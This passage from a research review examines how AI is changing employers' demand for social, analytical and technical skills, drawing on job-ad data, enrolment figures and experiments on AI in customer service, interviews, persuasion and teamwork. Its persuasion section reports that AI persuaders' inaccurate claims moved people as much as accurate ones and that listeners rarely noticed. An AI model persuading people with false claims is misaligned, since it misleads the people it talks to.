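| Decision-making | 59 | 13 | No clear change |
| Leadership | 35 | 10 | No clear change |
| Social | 87 | 8 | −2.5% |

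Demand for social skill grew overall but fell within the occupations that AI affects most. Part of the overall growth is probably due to longer skill lists, because the average job advertisement mentioned 7.3 per cent more skill groups in 2023 than in 2018. Feimi and colleagues find that AI increased the number of advertisements in exposed occupations by about 9 per cent a year, so the number asking for social skill still rose. They conclude that a mix of analytical skill and judgment is replacing social skill within these jobs.

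The table mostly reflects earlier kinds of AI, since the data include only 13 months after ChatGPT's release. The exposure measure also covers nine branches of AI, not just text generation. Deming and Kahn found a figure of 36 per cent in American advertisements for professional jobs, but it can't be compared with the 87 per cent here because they searched for a short list of keywords.

American evidence from after 2022 points the same way, though the change is tiny. In *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied 8.4 million job postings between 2021 and 2024 from 596 publicly listed US firms that had advertised for skills with tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. They measured the share of skills in each posting that fall into each of Deming and Kahn's ten groups. They compared types of job in which firms had asked for these tools with other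 types of job in the same occupation, before and after November 2022.

| Skill group | Change in share of listed skills (points) | Change relative to the average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social | −0.144 | −4.5 |
| Computer and software | −0.431 | −8.8 |
| Project management | +0.144 | +4.1 |

The fall in social skills amounts to about one in every 700 keywords that employers list. The rise in project management is borderline statistically significant, and the other seven groups did not change significantly. Employers may have added AI terms that fall outside the ten groups, which would reduce each group's share even if they still wanted the same social skills. Gulati and colleagues control for the number of skills listed, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

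Advertisements that asked for AI tools gave cognitive skills 43.7 per cent more weight than other advertisements, and traits such as self-management 44 per cent less. This difference reflects where firms first used AI more than how AI changed jobs, since over half of these advertisements were for computing and mathematical work. The firms are also not typical, because Gulati and colleagues chose ones that had recruited people with AI skills.

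The main evidence on the other side is the OECD working paper *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in Canada*, which covers jobs that do not need specialised AI skills. Over the previous decade, demand for social and language skills grew most in occupations highly exposed to AI. A comparison of individual workplaces showed the same rise, and more exposed workplaces also asked for fewer business, management and digital skills. But most of that decade came before generative AI, so the Canadian pattern may reflect the older trend towards work that needs social skills rather than a response to the new tools.

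Westby and colleagues also argue that the remaining junior software jobs shifted towards communication and problem solving. For each skill, they calculated the junior share of the advertisements that mention it and compared that with a prediction based on the trend over the year before ChatGPT. In November 2023 the share was 16.7 per cent for problem solving, against a predicted 13.1, and 20.9 per cent for interpersonal communication, against a predicted zero. The prediction for communication is zero only because a falling trend was extended until it reached zero, so that gap is not evidence of new demand. That leaves a modest gain for problem solving, which Deming and Kahn count as a cognitive skill.

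The accounting and consulting firm PwC makes a stronger claim. It reports that employers value judgment, creativity and leadership more as AI takes over routine tasks, according to Euronews' *Human skills increasingly in demand as AI reshapes labour market, PwC finds* (2026). PwC sells advice on adopting AI and managing staff through the change, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Leadership and judgment also differ from social skill in general. In the European data, demand for leadership and judgment held steady within occupations exposed to AI, while demand for social skill fell.

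### Building AI and ordinary programming

Among technical skills, demand has grown for building and adapting AI systems but weakened for ordinary programming. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) analysed about ten million US vacancies from 2018 to 2025. It found that demand for AI skills rose sharply after late 2022 at both small and large firms, and that the extra pay for them grew most at small and medium-sized firms. It also cites a 2025 study by Bone and others, which put the pay premium for AI skills at roughly 23 per cent, more than the premium for a master's degree.

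In France, PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) counts 178,000 postings that asked for AI skills in 2025, or 1.3 per cent of the total. PwC has the same interest here as noted earlier, and its data come from Lightcast, which sells them. But the figures only partly support the idea of an AI boom. These postings rose from 63,000 to 132,000 in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and grew by only 13,000 in 2025. Maurin finds that demand for general IT skills fell in France, so total technical demand can fall while its most specialised part grows.

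AI skills have not rescued junior developers. Westby and colleagues find that the share of software vacancies asking for AI or machine-learning skills rose from 10.5 to 13.1 per cent between October 2022 and October 2024. But software vacancies as a whole shrank. Junior vacancies that asked for at least one of these skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029 a month, a drop of 46 per cent, while senior ones fell from 4,338 to 3,934, a drop of 9 per cent. (The study itself gives 86 and 10 per cent, because it divides by the later figures.)

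Using AI has not become a large occupation of its own either. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu, 2025) examined 20,662 LinkedIn postings for five data and AI roles in April 2025. Only 72 were for prompt engineers, who write and refine instructions for AI models. These postings put about as much weight on communication (21.9 per cent) as on knowledge of AI (22.8 per cent). This may hint at the skills people need to direct AI, but 72 postings are too few to show much.

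The newest data cover ten countries, including Brazil and the United States, between December 2025 and May 2026. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence*, find that three quarters to four fifths of AI-related vacancies are in STEM occupations, and that they centre on the programming languages Python and SQL, machine learning and data analysis. This is partly because they searched for advertisements using terms such as data science and business intelligence. Even so, few of these openings would have suited a worker with good social skills and no technical training.

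### Interest rates, the hiring boom and the wording of advertisements

Higher interest rates could explain some of the fall in technical hiring. Technology firms often pay developers for years before a product earns money, so they cut back when borrowing becomes expensive. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and some would have slowed hiring even without AI. In a review of the conflicting evidence, Wang and colleagues cite Iscenko and Millet (2026), who attribute the decline in entry-level hiring to wider economic forces.

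Any slowdown hits young people hardest, because they are the ones looking for a first job. Employers also ask for more experience when applicants are plentiful, as Modestino and other colleagues had found after the 2008 recession. The extra four months or so of experience that software firms asked for in 2023 could therefore be a result of the many laid-off developers looking for work. The comparison with mechanical engineers doesn't rule this out, since manufacturers had no similar hiring boom to reverse.

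The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the fall in junior software vacancies, which began almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. But the French decline came mainly after late 2023, once professional tools were available, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

The best evidence that AI still played a part comes from American payroll data. The shortfall for young workers grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing occupations, and when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the end of a boom does not fully explain what followed.

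The study based on ADP data reports three weaknesses. The shortfall shrinks when it controls for the education that occupations require, either because something else is hurting graduates or because AI mainly affects graduate work. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT. The shortfall is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. The study describes its results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. A Brookings Institution review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, went further, judging the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

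AI may also be distorting job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Wiles and Horton (2025), who show that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. That would make growth in postings overstate growth in jobs, and could inflate the 20 per cent rise in postings for analytical, technical and creative work. An AI tool that drafts an advertisement may also add stock phrases about teamwork and communication, because the older advertisements it was trained on are full of them. Mentions of social skills would then rise without any change in what employers want. This makes the small declines in the American and European data somewhat more convincing, because longer and more formulaic advertisements should have raised the numbers.

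### Fewer computing students

Students have reacted to the weaker market for programmers. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), based on data from US colleges that report every year, finds that enrolment in computer and information science fell steeply in autumn 2026 while total enrolment barely changed.

| Change in enrolment, autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 (%) | Computer and information science | Health |
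|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year colleges | −12.4 | +6.2 |
| Undergraduates at two-year colleges | −12.3 | +4.3 |
| Graduate students | −10.4 | +2.0 |

The figures are preliminary, and the final ones are due in January. Health is a contrast, since it leads to jobs dealing with people, which an ageing population will keep creating.

The fall may have causes other than AI. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) points to costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. These could account for some of the fall at graduate level, where total master's enrolment dropped by 3.7 per cent. They can't explain why undergraduates left computing in particular, since total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent. A harder job market for new graduates in all fields probably made students more careful about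 their choice of subject. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, puts new graduates' unemployment rate at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

The drop also follows an unusually long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee's main campus rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024. It then fell 17 per cent in one year, but was still nearly twice the 2015 figure. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors majoring in the subject but only 34 juniors.

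Most of the students who stayed away in 2026 would have graduated around 2030, so the fall in enrolment will not reduce the supply of programmers much before then. When it does, programmers' pay could rise even if employers want no more of them than they do today. Economists studying pay and employment in the early 2030s will have to allow for the smaller supply before concluding that demand for technical skill has recovered.

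## Can AI do the social part of work itself?

AI can now handle some conversations at work as well as trained people can, and it is more persuasive than champion debaters in written arguments. People treat it as they would a person in some settings but not in others. Much of a manager's job is to keep a group working together for weeks and take responsibility for the result, and researchers have barely tested whether AI can do this.

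### Why tacit knowledge no longer protects conversation

Deming's 2017 explanation for the growth of social jobs depends on machines being bad at dealing with people, which takes tacit knowledge that programmers can't turn into rules. It also takes theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and feel from their behaviour. In his 2016 draft, Deming linked the problem to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and cited the Turing test as evidence. In that test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. In 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges, but only by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian with poor English.

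The argument shows that nobody can write down the rules of conversation, but a machine can acquire them in other ways, and language models do. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, point out that such systems infer patterns from examples and don't need instructions. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. If a woman writes in one passage that her father has died, the model has to favour words of consolation over words of congratulation to predict the reply. From many such passages, it picks up regularities that the writers themselves could not have stated. Developers then train it further on examples of the kind of reply they want. Although no programmer has defined tact, the model will probably produce a tactful email when asked to write one refusing an employee a raise.

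However, a model can learn only from what people have recorded. A transcript preserves what a negotiator said, but not what she noticed in the other side's faces or decided to leave unsaid. Much of what a good manager knows about her staff is never written down either. So some social knowledge is still hard for a machine to acquire, even though ordinary conversation no longer is.

### Recognising feelings and sounding caring

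Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six AI models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for the people who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out.

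| What the test asks | Six models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which emotion somebody would feel | 78 | 60 |
| Which two emotions a longer story describes | 85 | 67 |
| What somebody should do about an upsetting situation | 78 | 52 |

On the other two tests, the models averaged 86 per cent for coping with one's own emotions at work and 75 per cent for dealing with the emotions of a colleague or client.

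The models may have seen some of the questions during training, because all the questions for the three tests in the table are online. That probably isn't the main explanation for their scores, since they did equally well on the test of coping with one's own emotions, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as hard as the originals. Raters judged 88 per cent of its new scenarios not very similar to any original.

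Schlegel and colleagues tested the models in December 2024 and January 2025, and current ones probably score at least as well. The more serious limitation is that choosing the best answer from a list is easier than noticing, unprompted, that a colleague is upset. The study also left out the part of one test that measures how well people read emotions from nonverbal cues. That skill is close to what the eyes test measures, which was the only trait measure that predicted who was a team player in Weidmann and Deming's experiment.

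*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) asked 556 people to compare written replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of people chosen for the task and, in another experiment, than those of trained crisis responders. The preference remained when the raters knew which replies came from AI. But the raters were judging replies to other people. Somebody in trouble may also care whether the person replying has chosen to spend time on them, which comparing texts can't measure.

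### Customer service and job interviews

Both of these jobs consist largely of conversation, and firms have tried AI in them on a large scale. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced a tool in stages, built on GPT-3, that read each customer chat and suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 per cent more, while the best agents became only a little faster and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

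Agents with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones, and they kept some of the gain when the software went down. Customers were politer and asked to speak to a manager less often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool captured what the best agents do and passed it on to the others, which the argument from tacit knowledge had ruled out.

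This kind of AI partly substitutes for social skill, since a novice using it needs less skill to calm an angry customer. It could therefore reduce what employers pay for social skill, though the study has no data on wages or hiring. The agents were still responsible for every conversation and could ignore the AI's suggestions.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied job interviews conducted by AI. They worked with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent that said at the start that it was an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed all the interviews and decided whom to hire. The main comparison, between AI and human interviewers, covered 53,660 applications,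 according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by people, although the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month, partly because more of them received offers. But even among people who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to be there a month later. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired this way were no less productive.

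They attribute the gain to consistency. Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, but the AI covered more of the required topics on average and varied less between interviews. Its advantage should therefore be greatest where many people have roughly the same conversation over and over. An entry-level interview is a social task, but much of it is routine. A conversation with a senior candidate whom two firms want would be a harder test.

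The savings may also be smaller than they look. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. Technical problems affected 7 per cent of the AI interviews. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

### Persuasion and negotiation

The strongest evidence on current models comes from four persuasion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position in Britain from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people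 who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 paid hours of research, plus coaching on the AI | 9.7 |
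| AI | A written prompt | 13.9 |

The AI figure is the average for the first two experiments. The humans had good reason to try, since the best performers in every group but the first could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics. No individual human persuader had a reliably larger effect than the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Before that, it had been writing about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the new limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect very well. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were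 making things up.

The AI therefore seems to be more persuasive because it supplies more material, not because it reads people better. This matters for jobs because people can only listen so fast, which limits how much a salesperson can tell a customer face to face. An AI that had to speak would lose some of its advantage for the same reason. Still, the slowed AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after they had been coached. Relying less on facts didn't help the human persuaders either. In the 71 per cent of human conversations where persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening, the AI led by 6 points.

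In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 7p per person and the AI an extra 21p. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

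These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The conversations were also in writing and between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they recruited, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually persuasive.

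There is less evidence on negotiation, where both sides have to end up satisfied. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested AI as a go-between. Pairs of strangers first negotiated an agreement, with a bonus of up to $3 each that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. Each then talked to an AI, which tried to work out what both of them wanted and proposed a new deal that they could accept or reject. This led to better outcomes. However, improving an agreement that two people have already reached is easier than negotiating for one side against a skilled opponent.

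### Do people treat AI as they would treat a person?

An AI's skill at conversation is of limited use if people behave differently once they know they are dealing with a machine. The effect of knowing is hard to isolate, because a real AI differs from a person in both what it says and what people think of it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated it by using only human players and labelling each opponent on screen as human or AI. The 2,234 participants were put into groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two members could agree on a split and leave out the third.

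In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less per round than those with the human label. They were included in the final deal slightly less often (83.5 per cent of rounds against 88.2), but about 70 per cent of the earnings gap came from getting less when they were included. Opening offers already showed the bias. When players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. The earnings gap showed no clear sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

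The penalty was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. If that holds outside the laboratory, people who send an AI to bargain for them could get a worse deal however well it argues. People would then still do some of the negotiating themselves, though a game with a few pounds at stake is very different from a business deal.

Job applicants were much more willing to deal with AI. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78 per cent of those who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, and only 5 per cent of applicants interviewed by AI ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to a machine. They found the AI less natural, but they were as likely as other applicants to recommend the firm. The share of applicants reporting gender discrimination fell from 6.0 per cent with human interviewers to 3.3 per cent with AI.

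The difference probably comes from what people stand to lose. In the bargaining game, every point the "AI" gets is a point that somebody else could have had. An applicant gives up little by talking to a machine, can often book an interview sooner and may expect fairer treatment. Applicants also knew that the AI would only conduct the interview and a human would make the decision. Those with higher test scores were more likely to choose a human interviewer, perhaps because they expected to make a good impression.

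Debt collection may depend on people feeling an obligation to the caller. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and others which found that AI was less effective than humans at collection calls. One possible reason is that breaking a promise to a machine is less embarrassing than breaking one to a person, but the AI may also just have been less skilled at making the calls.

### Will people go on paying for human contact?

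Some economists expect demand for human contact to last even if machines become good at conversation, because customers value the person as well as the service. Deming cites a 2014 argument by Katz that demand is growing for workers who add a creative, personal touch and adapt what they make to each client. A live concert would be an extreme example, since people attend even though a recording is cheaper and often sounds better.

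The evidence on what people prefer is mixed. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. They considered their in-person friendships the strongest, and about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. But 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI relationships a medium rating than a high or low one. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

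In an American survey, Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), 46 per cent of boys and 33 per cent of girls saw chatbots as potential friends.

People who use an AI companion don't necessarily prefer it to a friend. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness came first. An experiment gives better evidence on cause, though it tested ordinary assistants rather than companions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people face to face and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI.

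Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, not for company. When they didn't have AI, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. People can therefore replace human contact with AI without deciding that they prefer it, and may be worse off as a result. This weakens the idea that people's general liking for human company will protect social jobs.

Even people who prefer a human may choose an AI if it is much cheaper. If an hour with a human adviser cost £40 and an hour with an AI cost £1, a client who found the two equally useful would pay for the human only if the contact itself was worth at least £39 to them. Some clients would pay that for help with a bereavement or a divorce, but few would for help with a phone bill. None of these studies measured how much extra people would pay for a human, so they can't show how many jobs such a preference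 would support. The 78 per cent of applicants who chose the AI interviewer did so when both options were free.

### Coordinating people and answering for the result

None of these experiments put an AI in charge of a group for long. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a full bargaining game took at most 20 minutes. The customer-support study followed agents for months, but each chat was a separate job. In the two workplace studies, human agents remained responsible for what they sent to customers, and human recruiters decided whom to hire.

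In Deming's theory, social skill pays because it lets people with different strengths divide up their work. He told Powell (2017), in *Strong social skills increasingly valuable to employers, study finds*, that each new group has to work out its members' roles. Doing that well means learning who is reliable, who overstates progress and who will not ask for help, and changing the plan when someone falls behind. AI that reads a team's messages could learn some of this, so the lack of a written record is less of an obstacle than it used to be. It is unclear whether people would work as hard for an AI coordinator as for a human one. Weidmann and Deming found signs that good team players help partly by getting others to try harder, but they did not test whether a machine can do the same.

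A manager can lose a bonus, a reputation or a job when a project fails, which gives colleagues and clients a reason to rely on her word. An AI has nothing comparable to lose, so a person or firm has to take responsibility for what it does. This matters because false claims moved listeners in the persuasion experiments as much as true ones did, and listeners rarely noticed the difference.

AI could also reduce demand for social skill by making colleagues less necessary. In Deming's model, two workers trade tasks because each is much better at some than at others. If AI helps people most with the tasks they are worst at, their performance becomes more even across tasks and they gain less from trading. There is a hint of this in customer support, where the tool helped most with fairly rare problems that agents had little experience of. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants also turned to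 other people only when they couldn't use AI. But nobody has measured whether AI is evening out performance across tasks in real jobs, and it could have the opposite effect by taking over the most uniform tasks and leaving people with the varied ones.

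## Which human skills does working with AI reward?

People who work well with AI tend to be good at asking questions and judging what it can answer. Being good at the work itself matters less than it does when they work alone. Experiments also suggest that AI can take the place of a colleague, which would make ordinary teamwork less valuable. A skill that gained value with computers may not gain value with AI, because the two take over different tasks. Computers took over work that followed rules and left persuasion, negotiation and open-ended analysis to people, but language models can do some of all three.

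### Two effects on teamwork

In Deming's model, social skills raise wages because colleagues with different strengths trade tasks, and good communicators lose less output in the exchange. AI could make trading tasks more or less valuable.

Suppose two consultants, Ana and Ben, each have to produce a spreadsheet, a report and some paperwork. Ana takes two hours to make a spreadsheet and six to write a report, and Ben takes six and two. Paperwork takes each of them four hours, so each needs 12 hours working alone. If Ana makes both spreadsheets and Ben writes both reports, each needs nine hours: four for those tasks, four for paperwork and one to explain things to the other. If they communicate well, the explaining takes only half an hour.

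| Hours each person needs | Working alone | Swapping, ordinary communicators | Swapping, good communicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 | 9 | 8.5 |
| AI does all the paperwork | 8 | 5 | 4.5 |
| AI cuts each person's slow task from 6 hours to 2.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 |

Without AI, good communication raises output per hour by about 6 per cent. If AI does the paperwork, at which Ana and Ben are equally good, all the remaining work is worth swapping, and good communication adds 11 per cent. If AI helps each of them with the task they are slow at, they do as well working alone, and good communication adds nothing.

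Deming's equations behave similarly. When a third of traded output is lost, reducing task dispersion (how much a worker's productivity varies between tasks) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the share of tasks each worker gets from a colleague from 30 to about 10 per cent. The gain from teamwork falls from 9 per cent to less than half of 1 per cent.

This is reasoning rather than a finding, and the model does not include AI. AI could also have both effects in the same job, by writing up an engineer's meeting minutes and helping her with a marketing plan.

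People might also come to swap tasks with AI. The valuable skill would then be passing work to a machine and taking it back with little loss, which may differ from getting on with colleagues.

### Can AI stand in for a colleague?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (*The Cybernetic Teammate*). Each spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as developing an idea for a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the results without knowing how each had been produced.

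| Compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Quality of the solution | Rise in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 |

Working with a colleague improved the solution by 0.24 standard deviations when nobody had AI, but by only 0.02 when everybody did. With controls for people's background, the figures are 0.31 and 0.09. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, so a colleague may still help when people have AI, though less than without it.

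The reason seems to be that AI helped people with what they were worst at. Without AI, R&D staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used it. Employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs of employees who regularly worked on them did without it. This matches the case in the bottom row of the consultants' table, where people no longer need each other's strengths.

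The experiment probably understates the value of a colleague on a longer project. The pairs met online for a single day to develop early ideas, and did not have to manufacture a product or settle a budget dispute. The AI groups had an hour's training in prompting that the others did not have, and their solutions were more than twice as long, which may have impressed the evaluators. People who had both a colleague and AI enjoyed the day most, so a firm might keep teams together to keep people motivated, even if one person with AI could do the work.

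### Leading people and leading AI

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether people who lead human teams well also lead teams of AI agents well. Each of 249 leaders led six teams of people and six teams of AI agents, and half of the leaders started with the AI teams. A leader and three followers had to solve a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down, and each follower had clues that nobody else could see. The leader typed questions to draw out the clues, then estimated how likely each of five answers was.

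As in Weidmann and Deming's experiment on team players, leaders earned credit when their teams repeatedly beat their predicted scores. Leaders one standard deviation above average in skill solved 53 per cent of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10 per cent.

Leaders' scores with human teams and with AI teams correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise in the two tests. The corrected figure was still 0.69 when the researchers controlled for the leader's own puzzle-solving, reasoning ability and typing speed. Good leaders of either kind of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but did not write more words.

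Leaders who expressed more positive feelings had more successful human teams, but not more successful AI teams. The ability to read emotions was also linked slightly more closely to success with human teams (0.45) than with AI teams (0.37), though the difference could be due to chance.

The AI agents in this experiment replaced human followers, holding clues and answering questions. Leaders did not have to give them long assignments or check their work. The result shows that skill at getting information out of a team carries over to AI, but not that a good manager of people will also be good at supervising AI that writes software for a day on its own.

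In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave some people an AI partner that could do more of the work. They randomly paired each of 2,234 Americans with another person or an agent built on GPT-4o to make online advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write text and choose or generate images. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had, but about 95 per cent of those with an AI partner worked it out.

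People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker in 40 minutes than people in human pairs, though a pair still made about a third more in total than one person with AI. Raters preferred the text made with AI and the images made by human pairs. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those made with AI and those made by human pairs performed about equally well. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the AI added.

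In human pairs, people who devoted 10 percentage points more of their messages to rapport and feelings submitted about 0.4 more advertisements, while people working with AI who did the same submitted slightly fewer. Messages about the task were associated with better-rated work in the AI group and worse-rated work in human pairs, but the differences were tiny, about 0.03 or 0.04 points on a seven-point scale for the text.

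People chose their own way of talking, so these are only correlations. A pair that was working fast, for example, may have had more time to chat. Still, the results fit those of Weidmann and colleagues, because in both experiments warmth went with better results in human teams but not in AI teams. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, working with AI still rewards asking the right question but not putting someone at ease, though employers count both as social skill.

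### Is working with AI a skill of its own?

Being good at a subject and being good at using AI in that subject are partly separate skills. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and Llama alone got 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised them by about 16.

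People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. In a second dataset, people saw the AI's advice with an explanation but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

Riedl and Weidmann separated each person's solo ability from their collaboration skill, meaning the part of their success with AI that solo ability doesn't predict. In simplified form:

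log-odds of a right answer with AI = 0.46 × solo ability + 0.65 × collaboration skill + other terms

Riedl and Weidmann measure solo ability on a log-odds scale, where one extra unit raises a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly to 73 per cent when a person works alone. With AI, the same extra unit raises a 50 per cent chance to only 61 per cent, while an extra standard deviation of collaboration skill raises it to 66 per cent. AI therefore roughly halved the reward for solo ability and created a reward for collaboration skill.

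They link this other factor to theory of mind. Language models rated each person's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and adapting to it. People with higher ratings did better with AI, and people also got better replies when they showed more of these signs than they usually did. The ratings were not clearly linked to how well people did alone.

The evidence that collaboration skill exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is a social skill. The estimated extra benefit of theory of mind when working with AI ranges from 0.02 to 1.26 in log-odds, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The estimated link between theory of mind and solo performance was 0.40, which is too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The theory of mind ratings are also based on the messages people sent to the AI, so a clear, detailed request could earn a high rating and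 a good reply even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann control for the length and readability of the messages, but accept that they can't show that theory of mind is the cause.

They expect stronger AI to make collaboration skill more valuable, because the skill helped more on questions that the AI usually got right. The benefit can't keep growing on questions with a single correct answer. If a person with AI is already right 98 per cent of the time, an extra standard deviation of collaboration skill adds only about 1 percentage point. Both models in the study are also far weaker than current ones. The skill is more likely to stay valuable in work where the person has information that the AI lacks, such as what a client really wants.

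### Forecasts that favour social skill

The most detailed forecast comes from two economists, Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker is better at some than at others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the rest. If document review is 20 per cent of a lawyer's work and interviewing clients is 40 per cent, automating the review raises the share of interviewing to 50 per cent. Leaving aside what happens to the occupation as a whole, the effect on an individual's pay is:

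change in log pay = weight of the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

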